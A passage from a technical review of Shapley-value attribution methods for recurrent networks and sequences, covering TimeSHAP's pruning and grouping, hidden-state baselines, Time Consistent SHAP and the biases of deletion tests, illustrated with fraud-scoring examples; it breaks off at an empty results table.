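If the hidden state and the latest event are the only players, the past predicts the latest event without fully determining it. The interventional explainer pairs the latest heart-rate reading with other patients' histories, many of which could not have preceded a reading of 150. The conditional explainer uses only histories that could have led to 150. With the formula that uses only the previous reading, the conditional explainer still gives the latest reading about 0.14 of the 0.28 to be divided. Conditioning can therefore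 credit the latest input with an effect that came from earlier ones.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that intervenes on the features but averages only over realistic combinations. For the heart-rate patient, the method would draw replacement readings from all patients and discard those that did not fit the history. This helps when many combinations are realistic. But when the memory copies an event exactly, only matching pairs remain, and the attributions are again 0.15 for the settings change and 0.15 for the memory.

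### Asymmetric Shapley values

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the players could join, including orders in which a transfer joins before the settings change that led to it. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow some orders to count more than others:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{players up to and including } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\big].$$

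Each $\pi$ is an order, and the weights $w(\pi)$ sum to 1. The attributions favour root causes if only orders in which causes join before their effects, or earlier events before later ones, have weight. The method loses symmetry but keeps the other Shapley properties. Frye, Rowat and Feige combine these orders with conditional replacements.

The difference is clearest when earlier events produce later ones. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.9 if the latest event is a large transfer and 0.1 otherwise. A fifth of all events are settings changes. A large transfer follows 60% of settings changes and 10% of other events, so the average score is 0.26. For a large transfer after a settings change, the explainer has to divide the 0.64 by which the score exceeds this average.

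| Type of value | Settings change | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.64 |
| Conditional, both orders | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Conditional, time order only | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In time order, the settings change raises the expected score from 0.26 to 0.58 by making a large transfer more likely, and the transfer then raises it to 0.9. The last row may be the most useful to an investigator who wants to know where the trouble began, but it is wrong as an account of what the network relied on. This network doesn't use its hidden state, so the settings change influenced the score only through the customer's behaviour.

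An earlier event also need not cause a later one. If a thief changed the settings and then made the transfer, the change may not have caused the transfer, but the time-ordered values would be the same as if it had. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, criticise the combination of asymmetric and conditional values for not accounting for common causes such as the thief. They propose interventions that follow the causal relations between the real-world quantities, which requires some knowledge of those relations.

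Frye, Rowat and Feige also tested their method on an LSTM that detects epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 steps. The time-ordered attributions fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten across the recording. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so later steps largely repeat the evidence in earlier ones. The running total of the time-ordered attributions also closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the first part of each recording.

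This is good evidence that the time-ordered values measure how much new information each step brings, but not that the LSTM relied mainly on the first 25 steps. The LSTM could have used later, redundant steps just as much. The contrast with ordinary Shapley values is also hard to interpret, because Frye, Rowat and Feige calculated the ordinary values with spliced data and the time-ordered values with conditional replacements.

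When events are added in time order, the latest event joins after all the others. Its share is therefore the real score minus the score without it, which equals the total of a frozen-state explanation that uses the same replacements. With zeros as the baseline, the time-ordered values for Model A are 0.6 for the settings change and 0.2 for the transfer, so the settings change gets the credit that the frozen-state explanation left in the base value. In Model B, where a settings change matters only if a large transfer follows, the values are 0 and 0.8, so the transfer gets all the credit for their joint effect.

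Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* that this is a general weakness. If the quantity to predict is the product of two independent inputs centred on zero, the input added second gets all the credit, although both matter equally. A method meant to favour root causes then favours the most recent input instead. They recommend asymmetric values for additive models, in which each feature contributes separately, but a gated recurrent network is not additive.

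## Giving the past its own share of the explanation

A programmer can attribute part of a prediction to the past by adding the hidden state as a feature, so that KernelSHAP sometimes replaces it with a neutral one. TimeSHAP, the method by Bento and colleagues, instead masks earlier events and has the network recompute its hidden state.

### The hidden state as an extra feature

Like any other feature, the hidden state needs a stand-in value for the coalitions that leave it out. If $h^*$ is this baseline state and $H$ is the new player, the value function is

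$$v(S) = \begin{cases} F\big(G(h_{t-1},\, x_t^S)\big) & \text{if } H \in S, \\ F\big(G(h^*,\, x_t^S)\big) & \text{if } H \notin S. \end{cases}$$

This works with an unmodified KernelSHAP library. The programmer adds a column to the table, with a 1 in the row to be explained and a 0 in the background row. The wrapper reads that column and starts the network from $h_{t-1}$ if the value is 1 or from $h^*$ if it is 0. It stores only two states and updates the network once per coalition.

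In the fraud example, a settings change, an ordinary login and a large transfer lead to a score of 0.9. The settings change raises every later score by 0.6 in Model A, but only the scores of large transfers in Model B. With the starting state as $h^*$, the scores are:

| Present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Transfer only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Past only | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

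The base value is 0.1 in both models. As with the flattened sequence, the past has a share of 0.6 and the transfer 0.2 in Model A, while the past has 0.3 and the transfer 0.5 in Model B.

The transfer's share is the average of its reset-state and frozen-state attributions, because the coalitions without $H$ are those of the reset-state game and the coalitions with $H$ are those of the frozen-state game. If the latest event has $M$ separate features, the mixture depends on how many of them are already present. When a feature joins $s$ others, its marginal contribution counts as

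$$\frac{M-s}{M+1}\,\Delta_{\text{reset}} + \frac{s+1}{M+1}\,\Delta_{\text{frozen}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is what the feature adds to the same $s$ features in that game. With ten features, the first to join gets 10/11 of its credit from the reset-state game, since the past has probably not joined yet. The last to join gets 10/11 from the frozen-state game.

The results depend on the choice of $h^*$. Suppose a programmer uses the average hidden state over all accounts, and half of the accounts have had a settings change. The average memory is then 0.5. Model A's base value rises to 0.4, and the past's share falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In Model B, the base value remains 0.1, but the past's share is 0.15 and the transfer's is 0.65. These attributions are relative to a history that no account has, because the memory in these models is always 0 or 1. The starting state at least occurs at the beginning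 of every sequence.

The explanation also doesn't identify which earlier event mattered, so an analyst who learns that the past contributed 0.6 still has to search the account history for the cause. Making each entry of the hidden state a separate feature would not help much, because a trained network usually mixes information from many events in each entry.

Combining the whole past into one player can even change its total share. Suppose a score rises by 0.6 only if an account has had a settings change, a login from a new device and a large transfer. If each event is a player, each gets 0.2, so the two earlier events get 0.4 together. If the hidden state represents both earlier events as one player, it and the transfer get 0.3 each. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang call a mismatch between a group's attribution and the sum of its members'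 attributions an "attribution conflict". They analyse it in terms of effects that need several inputs together and effects that need any one of several, and propose an extension of the Shapley value to deal with it.

### Switching off features, events or cells

TimeSHAP arranges a sequence as a matrix $X$ with one row for each of the $d$ features and one column for each of the $l$ events. For the example account,

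$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row records settings changes, and the bottom row records large transfers. The baseline matrix $B$ has the same shape, and every column is the same uninformative event $b$, such as the average event in the training data. In the example, $B$ is all zeros.

Bento and colleagues define three ways to combine the two matrices. In the formulas, $D_z$ is a matrix with the ones and zeros of the coalition vector $z$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

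A **feature-wise** perturbation multiplies from the left, which selects rows:

$$h^{f}_X(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)B.$$

An **event-wise** perturbation multiplies from the right, which selects columns:

$$h^{e}_X(z) = X D_z + B(I - D_z).$$

A **cell-wise** perturbation has a separate switch for every feature at every event. With the switches in a matrix $Z$ of ones and zeros, and $J$ as a matrix of ones, it is

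$$h^{c}_X(Z) = Z \odot X + (J - Z) \odot B.$$

| Perturbation | What one switch controls | Coalitions | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-wise | One feature at all events | $2^{d}$ | 4 |
| Event-wise | All features at one event | $2^{l}$ | 8 |
| Cell-wise | One feature at one event | $2^{d \times l}$ | 64 |

Only a cell-wise explanation can show both which feature mattered and when. A feature-wise explanation keeps or replaces a feature's whole history at once, so it can show that settings changes mattered but not when they happened. An event-wise explanation keeps or replaces whole events, so it shows when something important happened but not which of the event's features was responsible.

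All three keep the length of the sequence and the order of its events fixed. Switching off an event replaces it with the baseline event rather than deleting it. The network still updates its hidden state at that step, so the state always matches the altered history.

In the example, the event-wise attributions match the shares obtained with the hidden-state feature, except that the past's share now goes to the settings change and the login gets zero. The feature-wise and cell-wise explanations contain the same numbers because each feature differs from its baseline at only one event.

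At every level the attributions add up to $f(X) - f(B)$, since switching everything off always gives $B$ and switching everything on gives $X$. But the levels can divide this total differently. For example, if the second event had been another settings change instead of a login, either change would be enough to make the transfer suspicious in Model B.

| Explanation of Model B | Settings changes | Transfer |
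|---|---|---|
| Feature-wise | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Event-wise | 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.6 |

The transfer gets more credit in the event-wise explanation because it is indispensable, while each settings change can substitute for the other. The feature-wise explanation switches both changes off together, so this redundancy doesn't affect it. Both explanations give correct Shapley values, but an analyst who adds up the event chart to check the feature chart will find that the totals don't match.

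The feature-wise version is the easiest replacement for a row-by-row explanation. It has the same number of players as KernelSHAP applied to the latest event, and so the same number of coalitions. Each run of the model takes longer because the network has to read the whole sequence, but the explanation accounts for past events.

### Pruning the oldest events

An account with 100 events has $2^{100}$ event-wise coalitions. TimeSHAP reduces this number by treating all events before a cutoff as one player, with the cutoff chosen so that those events have almost no combined effect.

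It tests a possible cut after event $i$ by dividing the sequence into an old block, events 1 to $i$, and a recent block with the rest. With only two players, the exact Shapley value of the old block is

$$\phi_{1:i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(X_{1:i}, B_{i+1:l}) - f(B)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(X) - f(B_{1:i}, X_{i+1:l})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the old events when the recent ones are absent, and the second is their effect when the recent ones are present. The algorithm takes a tolerance $\eta$ from the user and proceeds as follows:

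1. Start with $i = l - 1$, so that the old block contains everything except the latest event.
2. Calculate $\phi_{1:i}$ from the four scores in the formula.
3. If $|\phi_{1:i}| \le \eta$, stop and prune events 1 to $i$.
4. Otherwise, move the cut one event further back and return to step 2.
5. If no cut passes, prune nothing.

The algorithm returns the shortest recent stretch for which the old block's attribution is within the tolerance. Suppose the account had 97 ordinary logins before the three events of the fraud example, and the tolerance $\eta$ is 0.01. With Model A, cutting after event 99 or 98 leaves the settings change in the old block, so the block's attribution is 0.6. Cutting after event 97 leaves only logins in the old block, so its attribution is zero and the algorithm stops there.

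Two of the four scores, $f(X)$ and $f(B)$, are the same for every cut, so each cut the search tries needs only two new runs of the model. Even if the algorithm tries all $l - 1$ cuts, it needs no more than $2l$ runs, and in this case it needs eight.

Pruning leaves $l - i$ recent events and one block, which reduces the number of coalitions by a factor of $2^{i-1}$, from $2^l$ to $2^{l-i+1}$. In the example account, the number falls from $2^{100}$ to 16. If the cut had come after event 85, there would have been 65,536 coalitions.

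KernelSHAP normally samples coalitions, so pruning reduces the running time by far less than that factor. With SHAP's default settings, it would sample about 2,000 coalitions with or without pruning. That is around 3% of the 65,536 coalitions that remain after pruning, but a negligible fraction of the original $2^{100}$, so the estimates should vary less from run to run after pruning. A user can also choose a smaller sample.

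The algorithm tests the old events together so that it doesn't discard many small effects that add up. If each of 200 events adds 0.001 to the score, it can prune only the ten oldest at a tolerance of 0.01. That leaves 191 players, counting the pruned events as one, so pruning helps little when influence is spread evenly over a long sequence. It works well when most of the influence is recent, as Bento and colleagues found for the fraud cases they studied.

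### Grouping the cells

Pruning alone leaves too many cells for cell-wise explanations. Fifteen recent events with 30 features each, for example, still have 450 cells. TimeSHAP therefore calculates the event-wise and feature-wise attributions first and uses them to choose which cells to perturb separately.

If the user selects the three most important events and the four most important features, the 12 cells where they meet become separate players. The other features of each selected event form one group per event, and the other events of each selected feature form one group per feature. The remaining recent cells form a single group, and the pruned events form another. That makes $12 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 21$ players and about two million coalitions, from which KernelSHAP can draw a useful sample.

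The selection can miss a cell whose effect disappears in the totals. Imagine a model that simply adds the contributions of its cells, with these values for two events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hour | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Both events and both features get attributions of zero, so TimeSHAP would select none of them, even though each cell moves the score by 0.2. Such exact cancellation must be rare, but the cells that appear separately in a TimeSHAP chart may not be the most influential.

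### A pruned block is a hidden-state feature

TimeSHAP's old block and the extra hidden-state feature are closely related. Events 1 to $i$ can affect the score only through the hidden state at step $i$. When the block is on, this is the real state $h_i$. When the block is off, it is the state that follows $i$ baseline events:

$$\tilde h_i = \underbrace{G(\cdots G(G(h_0, b), b) \cdots,\, b)}_{i \text{ updates}}.$$

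Because the events in the block switch on and off together, every coalition produces either $h_i$ or $\tilde h_i$ as the hidden state at step $i$. Switching the block is therefore the same as switching the hidden state between these two values.

If one switch controls the block of all cells before the latest event, and each feature of the latest event has its own switch, the result is the game with the hidden state as an extra feature and $h^* = \tilde h_{t-1}$. Adding the hidden state as a feature is therefore a special case of whole-sequence perturbation. A frozen-state explanation is the same game with the block's switch always on.

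The equivalence depends on the choice of baseline state. Using $h_0$ compares the real history with no history, while TimeSHAP compares it with a history of average events. The two comparisons differ when $\tilde h_{t-1}$ differs from $h_0$, as it does in most trained networks, though not in the fraud example. The average hidden state in the training data generally matches neither.

TimeSHAP's software interface suits this shortcut. The user's function can return the hidden state along with the scores. In the PyTorch example by Bento and colleagues, the function also takes an optional second argument, which the program can use to pass a state back in.

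With those two abilities, a program can process the old block once with real events and once with baseline events, store both states, and start each coalition from the appropriate one. If 85 of 100 events are in the block, each coalition takes 15 updates instead of 100. The package probably works this way, since there is little other reason for an explainer to give the model a state, but its documentation doesn't describe the internals.

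The option should affect the speed but not the attributions, since the stored states are the ones the network would have computed anyway. Developers can test this by explaining the same sequence with and without the returned state, using the same random seed and cut. The results should agree apart from rounding, and a larger difference suggests that the function returns an incomplete state. LSTMs are especially prone to this error because their state consists of two vectors, which the function must return in a nested structure.

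### When old events cancel

A block with an attribution near zero can contain events that matter. Consider a model that raises its score by 0.3 after a settings change and lowers it by 0.3 after the customer passes an identity check:

$$y_t = 0.5 + 0.2\,a_t + 0.3\,m_t - 0.3\,r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the customer has ever passed the check, and the other symbols are as before. An account has a settings change, then an identity check, then a large transfer, and its score is 0.7. TimeSHAP first tests the cut just before the transfer. Including the two earlier events doesn't change the score, with or without the transfer, so their attribution is zero and the algorithm prunes them.

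| Explanation | Settings change | Identity check | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| With pruning | 0 for both together | | 0.2 |

The attributions add up correctly either way. But if a thief passed the identity check with stolen documents, the investigator needs to know about the check, because the score would have been 1.0 without it.

The algorithm stops at the first cut that passes, so it never tries the one after the settings change, where the old block would have had an attribution of 0.3. Testing every cut would reveal the problem and still take at most $2l$ runs. In an additive model, an event's attribution is the difference between the values of two successive old blocks, so if all the blocks are within $\eta$ of zero, no event in them can have an attribution larger than $2\eta$. This bound isn't guaranteed to hold in a gated network, but a block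 value that rises again at earlier cuts is a clear warning. The package can plot the pruning results, which makes such a rise easier to spot if the plot covers the full sequence.

The two effects averaged in $\phi_{1:i}$ can also cancel. Suppose the old events raise the score from 0.3 to 0.5 when the recent events are absent, but lower it from 0.7 to 0.5 when they are present. The average is zero, so the algorithm prunes the old events even though the real score would be 0.2 higher without them. A stricter rule could require both effects to be within the tolerance. This would need no extra runs, since the algorithm already has all four scores.

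The name TimeSHAP is used for more than one pruning rule, so users should check which one their software applies. The TimeSHAP class documented in *shap enhanced.explainers.TimeSHAP* keeps a chosen number of the highest-ranked inputs after a rough first pass. It could retain an important old event and drop a trivial recent one, which the algorithm by Bento and colleagues cannot do. The documentation also lists WindowSHAP, by Nayebi and colleagues, which divides the sequence into windows to reduce the computation. If each window is one player, 100 events in ten equal windows have 1,024 coalitions, but the effects of events within a window can cancel, as they do in a pruned block.

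### Exact formulas for linear models

If a model is simple enough, we can calculate the past's share of the explanation without sampling. Villani and colleagues derive attribution formulas for several standard forecasting models besides the autoregressive one. As in the autoregressive model, each attribution is a coefficient times the difference between a value and its stand-in.

A recurrent network without its gates and other nonlinear functions has attributions of this form too. If $h_t = U h_{t-1} + V x_t$ and $y_t = c^{\top} h_t$, the attribution of event $j$ is

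$$\phi_j = c^{\top} U^{\,t-j}\, V\,(x_j - b).$$

In a linear network, each step after an event multiplies its effect by $U$. If $U$ is the scalar 0.9, an event from ten steps ago has about 35% of the effect it would have had as the latest event. When the hidden state is treated as a single feature with baseline $\tilde h_{t-1}$, its attribution is exactly the sum of the earlier events' attributions, so grouping those events changes only the level of detail.

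One of the formulas shows how easily an explanation can miss a model's memory. A moving-average model predicts the next value from its recent forecast errors instead of from recent values. To write it in terms of values, Villani and colleagues replace each error with the difference between two consecutive values. This is correct only if every forecast equals the previous value. In general, an error depends on a forecast, which depends on earlier errors, and so on back to the start of the series, so the errors work much like a hidden state.

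In the simplest case, the model adds half of its last error to a constant. The true weights on the most recent values are then 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on. The substitution instead gives weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on the two most recent values and zero on all earlier ones, and the final formula omits the minus sign. The paper's formula for ARMA models, which combine autoregressive and moving-average terms, relies on the same substitution. So does its formula for VARMAX models, which forecast several series jointly and can include outside variables. The substitution does not affect the result for purely autoregressive models.

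### Time Consistent SHAP

The other proposal by Villani and colleagues, Time Consistent SHAP, keeps the number of players small by never switching events separately. It comes from a problem in the theory of cooperative games played over time. If firms agree at the start how to share their joint earnings, one may later do better by leaving. A payment schedule avoids this if, at every stage, what a player has already received plus its Shapley value in the rest of the game equals the share agreed at the start.

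For a prediction, the players are the features, and the game proceeds along the sequence. The method starts with the feature-wise explanation of the whole sequence, which is the same as TimeSHAP's. It then fixes the first event at its real values, switches the features off only in the later events, and calculates the Shapley values again. It repeats this with the first two events fixed, then the first three, and so on. If $\phi(k, i)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ when the first $k$ events are fixed, the payment for the next event is

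$$\beta(k, i) = \phi(k, i) - \phi(k+1, i).$$

Each stage is a frozen-state explanation with a different freezing point. The last one before everything is fixed is the ordinary frozen-state explanation of the latest event. For Model B and the original account, the stages are:

| Events held fixed | Settings changes | Large transfers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| First | 0 | 0.8 |
| First two | 0 | 0.8 |
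| All three | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting each row from the one above gives the attributions. At the first event, the settings feature gets 0.3 and the transfer feature gets −0.3. At the second, both get zero. At the third, the transfer feature gets 0.8.

The −0.3 is odd because the account made no large transfer at the first event and the value there already equalled its baseline. A cell-wise Shapley explanation would give that cell zero. The two attributions at the first event also cancel, so the settings change gets zero in total and the transfer gets 0.8, as in the frozen-state explanation. In general, an event's attributions add up to the change in the score when that event is added to all the earlier ones, with the later ones absent. The event totals therefore equal those of asymmetric Shapley values in strict time order with the same baseline, and have the same bias towards the latest event.

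In return, the method needs only $W \times 2^N$ coalitions for $W$ steps and $N$ features, instead of $2^{W \times N}$. For ten steps and seven features, that is 1,280 instead of about $10^{21}$. But an event-wise explanation of the same ten steps needs only 1,024, and it can divide joint effects between earlier and later events.

Villani and colleagues tried Time Consistent SHAP on an LSTM that processed household electricity data in windows of ten steps. They compared it with KernelSHAP on the flattened window, using 1,000 perturbed inputs for each method and zeros as the baseline. KernelSHAP's attributions were smaller and had a similar shape at every step, while Time Consistent SHAP's had larger spikes that moved depending on the step. The two methods generally gave large attributions for different predictions.

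Some disagreement is inevitable, because the methods divide different quantities. Villani and colleagues read the oldest step in their charts as a feature's overall importance and the newest as the prediction's sensitivity to the last step. That reading fits the stage values $\phi$ in the table above, which overlap, rather than the payments $\beta$, which add up to the prediction minus the base value. Sampling error may also have contributed to the disagreement, since 1,000 inputs cover very little of the flattened game. Villani and colleagues suggest that Time Consistent SHAP may avoid KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent, but this seems doubtful because each stage still places artificial zeros after a real history.

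They also used KernelSHAP's attributions to find events that influenced many predictions. A reading appears in several overlapping windows, so they added up its attributions across them. In the fraud example, the settings change would get $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8$ over the three scores in Model A but $0 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.3$ in Model B. A bank could use such totals to find the event that started a long run of high scores. In the electricity data, most jumps in the target coincided with surges in the total for one room's meter, as expected when somebody turns on an appliance. Villani and colleagues judged this from charts of selected features and had no known correct attributions to compare with. The match is encouraging, but it does not show which method described the LSTM more accurately.

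## What the experiments show about whole-sequence perturbation

The earliest evidence comes from Feedzai's fraud model, whose alerts Bento and colleagues explained with TimeSHAP. Their data contain about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% are logins, 20% are transactions and 10% are changes to account settings. The model scores only the transactions. On the test set, it caught 79.9% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89% of legitimate cases.

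### The fraud alerts

Bento and colleagues explained the first positive prediction in every sequence that had one. On average, the latest transaction contributed 0.28 to the score, or 41% of the total, and earlier events contributed the other 59%. The four events before it averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 each, and older events averaged about zero. But a significant number of sequences had an influential event between 5 and 20 steps back.

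The 41% applies only to first alerts. A first alert occurs when a transaction pushes the score over the threshold, so the latest event probably matters more in first alerts than in later alerts on the same account.

Two alerts show how much the balance can vary.

| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the sequence | 47 | 286 |
| Score | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Latest transaction | 0.36 | 0.001 |
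| One event earlier | close to 0 | 0.24 |
| Two events earlier | close to 0 | 0.089 |
| Three events earlier | close to 0 | 0.049 |
| Four events earlier | 0.17 | 0.48 |

In sequence A, the latest transaction was for an unusually large amount, and the cell containing that amount accounted for 0.21 of the score. The other influential event was an earlier transaction, and the three events between them were logins. In sequence B, somebody changed the account's settings from a location the customer had never used, logged in, and made three transactions. Fraud analysts have seen this pattern in many stolen accounts. By the third transaction, the sequence contained enough information for the network to flag fraud.

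Sequence B strongly supports including past transactions in the explanation. If the last transaction added almost nothing to any coalition, a frozen-state explanation would have a base value of about 0.84 and little to divide among that transaction's features. However, the transaction's average contribution of 0.001 could also come from positive and negative effects that cancel, so only a frozen-state run could confirm this.

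### The missing comparison

Bento and colleagues do not report a test of KernelSHAP alongside TimeSHAP. They infer that other post-hoc methods would give the latest event 100% of the importance from what those methods can switch off. A test could have shown how far KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP disagree about the latest transaction. For example, TimeSHAP gave the amount in sequence A a value of 0.21. A frozen-state explanation might have given it much more, as in Model B, or about the same, as in Model A.

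No later study appears to compare frozen-state and whole-sequence attributions for the same predictions of a recurrent network. Several papers from 2026 test KernelSHAP, but they perturb the whole input, so their results are not evidence for or against the original complaint.

The fraud analysts' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they know what account takeovers look like, but not what the network computes. An explainer that always credited settings changes would also have matched their expectations in sequence B, even if the network had relied on something else.

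The result for age is more convincing because a later audit used other means to confirm the fault it pointed to. TimeSHAP gave the client's age an average attribution of 0.09, one of the highest for any feature, and the audit found that the model raised more false alarms for older clients. A frozen-state explanation might have missed this. A client's age accompanies every event, so replacing it in the latest event would leave all the earlier copies in the hidden state.

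### Pruning and stability

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP's pruning of old events on 1,000 randomly chosen alerts. They sampled up to 32,000 coalitions for each explanation, enough to cover every coalition of about 15 events. They ran each explanation ten times and divided the standard deviation of the attributions by their mean.

| Tolerance | Median number of events | Longest sequence | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
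|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

The chosen tolerance of 0.025 cut the median sequence to a tenth of its length. The average length fell less, from 182.1 events to 32.9, because some sequences had influential events far back. At least one sequence kept 1,130 events.

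A relative standard deviation of 0.98 is still high, because it means attributions typically varied between runs by about as much as their average size. Dividing by the mean inflates this figure for events with attributions near zero, so the important events were probably more stable than it suggests.

Less variation does not imply more accuracy either. A very high tolerance would merge every event except the latest into one player, leaving two players whose values the program could calculate exactly. Ten runs would then produce identical values, but those values would not show which earlier event mattered.

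Bento and colleagues consider pruning necessary for accurate results, but this may depend on how the explainer samples coalitions. Zhao and colleagues did not prune. Their method, TempShap, adds inputs in a random order and then in the reverse order. For an LSTM that forecast temperature from 336 inputs, 32 such pairs of orders gave attributions with a relative error of about 4%, measured against a longer run. That takes 21,568 runs of the model per prediction, fewer than TimeSHAP's 32,000 coalitions. The two methods' errors are not directly comparable, because the models differ and because large attributions dominate one error measure while small ones can dominate the other. But the gap is large enough that KernelSHAP's sampling may be partly responsible for TimeSHAP's instability. TempShap was less precise for a Transformer that forecast exchange rates, with an error of 36%.

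### Choosing a baseline for a whole sequence

A whole-sequence explainer replaces many events at once, so its results depend heavily on the baseline. TimeSHAP's baseline is an average event, which is hard to interpret when events come in different types. In the fraud data, it would be a mixture of 70% login, 20% transaction and 10% settings change. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common category instead, which in the fraud data would be a login. With either baseline, replacing the latest transaction creates a sequence that ends in an event the bank's model would never score.

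An average baseline can also hide a model's sensitivity to a feature. A constant feature always equals its own average, so it gets an attribution of zero even if the model would respond strongly to other values. Two features in the fraud data had attributions of zero in every sequence, and Bento and colleagues discovered that each was constant throughout the data. They present this as an example of TimeSHAP helping developers find faults, but the zeros don't show whether the model was sensitive to those features.

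Zeros are a common alternative because they are assumed to carry no information. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this by training the ROCKET classifier on 49 two-class datasets and then giving it all-zero series. If zeros were uninformative, the classifier should have given the two classes similar probabilities, but in 42 cases it gave one class a probability above 95%.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim recommend a baseline that the model scores near 0.5, so that the attributions explain why it chose one class over the other. They tested the idea on artificial series with two bursts of sine waves. A hand-written rule counted the cycles in each burst, added the two frequencies and gave a positive result if the sum exceeded 60. Because they wrote the rule, they could also specify the correct attributions. The last column below shows how closely the estimated attributions matched the correct ones,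 where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

| Baseline | Model's average confidence | Agreement with the correct attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Average of the two class averages | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Real training series | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| A series at the decision threshold | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The differences are large, but the test favours a baseline at the threshold. Le Nguyen and Ifrim defined the correct attribution of each burst by comparing its frequency with 30, which is half the threshold. The threshold series consists of two bursts at that frequency. When they instead explained the sum of the frequencies relative to zero, the all-zero baseline scored 0.92.

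So the right baseline depends on what the reader wants to compare the prediction with. A bank that wants to know why an account scored higher than a typical account needs a typical one as the baseline. If it wants to know why the score crossed the alert threshold, a sequence that scores close to the threshold would be more useful.

The model of Hertel and colleagues needs no stand-in values because it learned to make predictions from incomplete inputs. They tested it on artificial electricity data and compared its explanations with Shapley values from the process that generated the data. The explanations ranked the features almost correctly but underestimated the effect of the month. Explanations of an ordinary Transformer, computed with sampled stand-in values, were further off, especially for past load, hour and weekday. This is encouraging, but neither model was recurrent, and because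 the comparison involved two different models, some of the difference in accuracy may come from what each had learned.

### Why deletion tests favour some explainers

Most researchers have no correct attributions to compare with, so they use deletion tests. They remove the inputs that an explainer ranks highest and measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes. A larger change is supposed to mean a better explanation. But the test also has to replace the removed inputs with something, so it needs its own baseline.

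A linear model shows why this matters. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, replacing feature $i$ with $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - b_i),$$

which is also the feature's Shapley value under the baseline $b$. An explainer that uses the same baseline as the test therefore ranks the features in exactly the order that lowers the output fastest. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the values are 10 and 2.

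| Stand-in values | Drop after removing the first feature | Drop after removing the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 and 0 | 1 | 6 |

An explainer that uses zeros ranks the first feature higher. Its ranking passes a deletion test that uses zeros but fails one that uses the second pair of stand-in values, although the model and the explanation are the same.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved related results for linear models. If the test replaces inputs with zeros, methods that multiply each weight by its input, or do something equivalent, score best. If it adds random noise instead, the size of the input no longer matters, and methods that report the weight alone score best. They also compared more than 15 explainers on a photograph classifier, using over 2,000 images, and found that the ranking changed considerably with the choice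 of replacement.

A reversed version of the test, which starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels, gave steadier rankings. But about 80% of its score came from images unlike any real photograph. The rankings may have been steady simply because every method scored higher the sooner it got past those images.

Zhao and colleagues provide similar evidence for sequences. They trained three types of model on three datasets, three times each, for 27 runs. They compared their Shapley rankings with those from leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time, and PAX-TS, which makes small local changes to the input. Both versions of the test used the same rankings from each explainer and differed only in the replacement values.

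| Replacement in the deletion test | Runs in which Shapley beat leave-one-out | Runs in which Shapley beat PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 26 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Value predicted from the remaining inputs | 11 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The Shapley method used training averages as its baseline, so the first test matched that baseline. Another version, with TimeSHAP's cells as players, lost its advantage in the same way, beating PAX-TS in 24 runs under the first test and in 4 under the second.

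Poor predictions do not seem to explain the reversal. The predicted replacements were sometimes less accurate than plain averages on one dataset, but even without that dataset, the Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs.

The second test is also biased. If a reading is easy to predict from its neighbours, deleting it removes little information, even if the model relied on it heavily. A low score on this test can therefore result from redundancy in the data as well as from a bad explanation.

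### Realistic replacements

Menadjiev and colleagues addressed this bias by scoring every explainer under two removal rules. One splices in replacement values even if the result doesn't look like real data, and the other uses a generator to fill the missing stretch with plausible values. Their own method, GRAIL, uses the same kind of generator for its explanations. It divides a signal into meaningful regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and treats each feature of a region as a player.

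The scores below are rank correlations between the attributions and the changes in the model's output when the test removes each region. In each pair, the first score is for realistic replacements and the second for splicing.

| Data | GRAIL | TimeSHAP | WindowSHAP (dynamic) | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
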